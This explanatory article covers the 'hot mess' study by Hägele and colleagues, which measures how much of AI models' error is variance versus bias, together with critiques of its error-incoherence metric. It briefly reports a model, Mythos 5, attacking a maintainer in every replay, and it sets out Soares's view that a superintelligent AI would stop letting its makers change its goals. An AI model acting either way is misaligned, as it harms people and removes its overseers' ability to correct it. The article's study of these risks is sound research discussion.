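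Suppose two machines repeatedly fill an order for 1,000 paperclips. One makes 1,100 every time, so its squared bias is 100², or 10,000, and its variance is zero. The other makes 900 half the time and 1,100 half the time. Its average is exactly right, so its squared bias is zero, and its variance is 10,000. Their errors are equally large, but the first machine's error-incoherence is 0 and the second's is 1, because variance accounts for none of the first machine's error and all of the second's. A paperclip maximizer would resemble the first machine, because it would overshoot every time.

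The study tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The models generally attempted each question at least 30 times. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a mathematical function.

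| What changed | Effect on error-incoherence |
|---|---|
| Longer reasoning or more actions | Rose in every setting |
| Larger Qwen3 model, easy questions | Fell |
| Larger Qwen3 model, hardest questions | Tended to rise, but the trend was noisy |
| Larger network imitating the valley program | Rose |
| Larger allowance for reasoning | Fell slightly, except for Sonnet 4 |
| Averaging several answers | Fell |

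The result for longer reasoning is the most robust. Questions that take longer are usually harder, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the *same* question. The longer attempts were much less consistent, although average accuracy was about the same. Averaging several answers divides the variance by the number of answers. If variance caused half of a model's error, averaging 32 answers would cut its share of the remaining error to about 3%. A machine acting in the world can rarely average its attempts, because many actions, such as those involved in running a factory, can't be undone.

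Hägele and colleagues see this as evidence that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the paperclip scenario. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

RobertM, a contributor to LessWrong, objects in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that the measure has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. A model that almost never fails can score close to 1 if its few failures vary, while a rock is perfectly coherent. The study's coding measure shows how this happens. If a model passes a software test with probability $p$, its squared bias is $(1-p)^2$ and its variance is $p(1-p)$. These add up to $1-p$, so for that one test

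$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{p(1-p)}{1-p} = p$$

The score is the pass rate. A model that always fails the test scores 0, and one that fails once in a hundred attempts scores 0.99. A high score is therefore poor evidence that a model has no goals. The scoring doesn't account for the result of comparing long and short attempts, however, because their success rates were similar.

RobertM also found that the effect of size was mixed. With Google's Gemma 3 models, error-incoherence fell with size in four of five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest group. In the valley experiment, the smaller networks were biased because they couldn't follow the path, not because they had a different goal. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't settle the paper's conclusion. One of the researchers replied to RobertM that some of the writing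 had overstated what the results imply for superintelligence, and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they measured.

Other evidence suggests that models are getting better at keeping to a purpose. In November 2026, METR reported that public models succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. If failures occur at a constant rate, the chance of an unrecovered failure per hour of human work has fallen from 50% to about 2.5%. Staying on an assigned task differs from having a lasting goal of one's own, but it takes much of the same ability. Mythos 5 also failed consistently, attacking the maintainer in every replay. That error was all bias by Hägele and colleagues' measure, although every replay copied the same run, which makes consistency more likely.

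The study also barely addresses Bostrom's version of the paperclip problem. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts, how far the model departs from its training objective and how far that objective departs from what people wanted. They believe the objectives in their tasks were essentially correct. They worry that if an objective were badly chosen, the second part would dominate as models improved. A model trained perfectly to make as many paperclips as possible would have only the second kind of error.

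An AI without a coherent goal wouldn't necessarily be safe either. One commenter noted that Google is probably less coherent than when it had fewer than ten employees, yet it is far more capable. Soares expects the first powerful AIs to have many conflicting drives and no single goal. He thinks such an AI would resolve these conflicts as it became superintelligent, in ways its makers couldn't predict, and by then would no longer let them change the result. A reader questioned why an AI would resolve its conflicts, since humans, the only general intelligences so far, have remained unsure of their goals.
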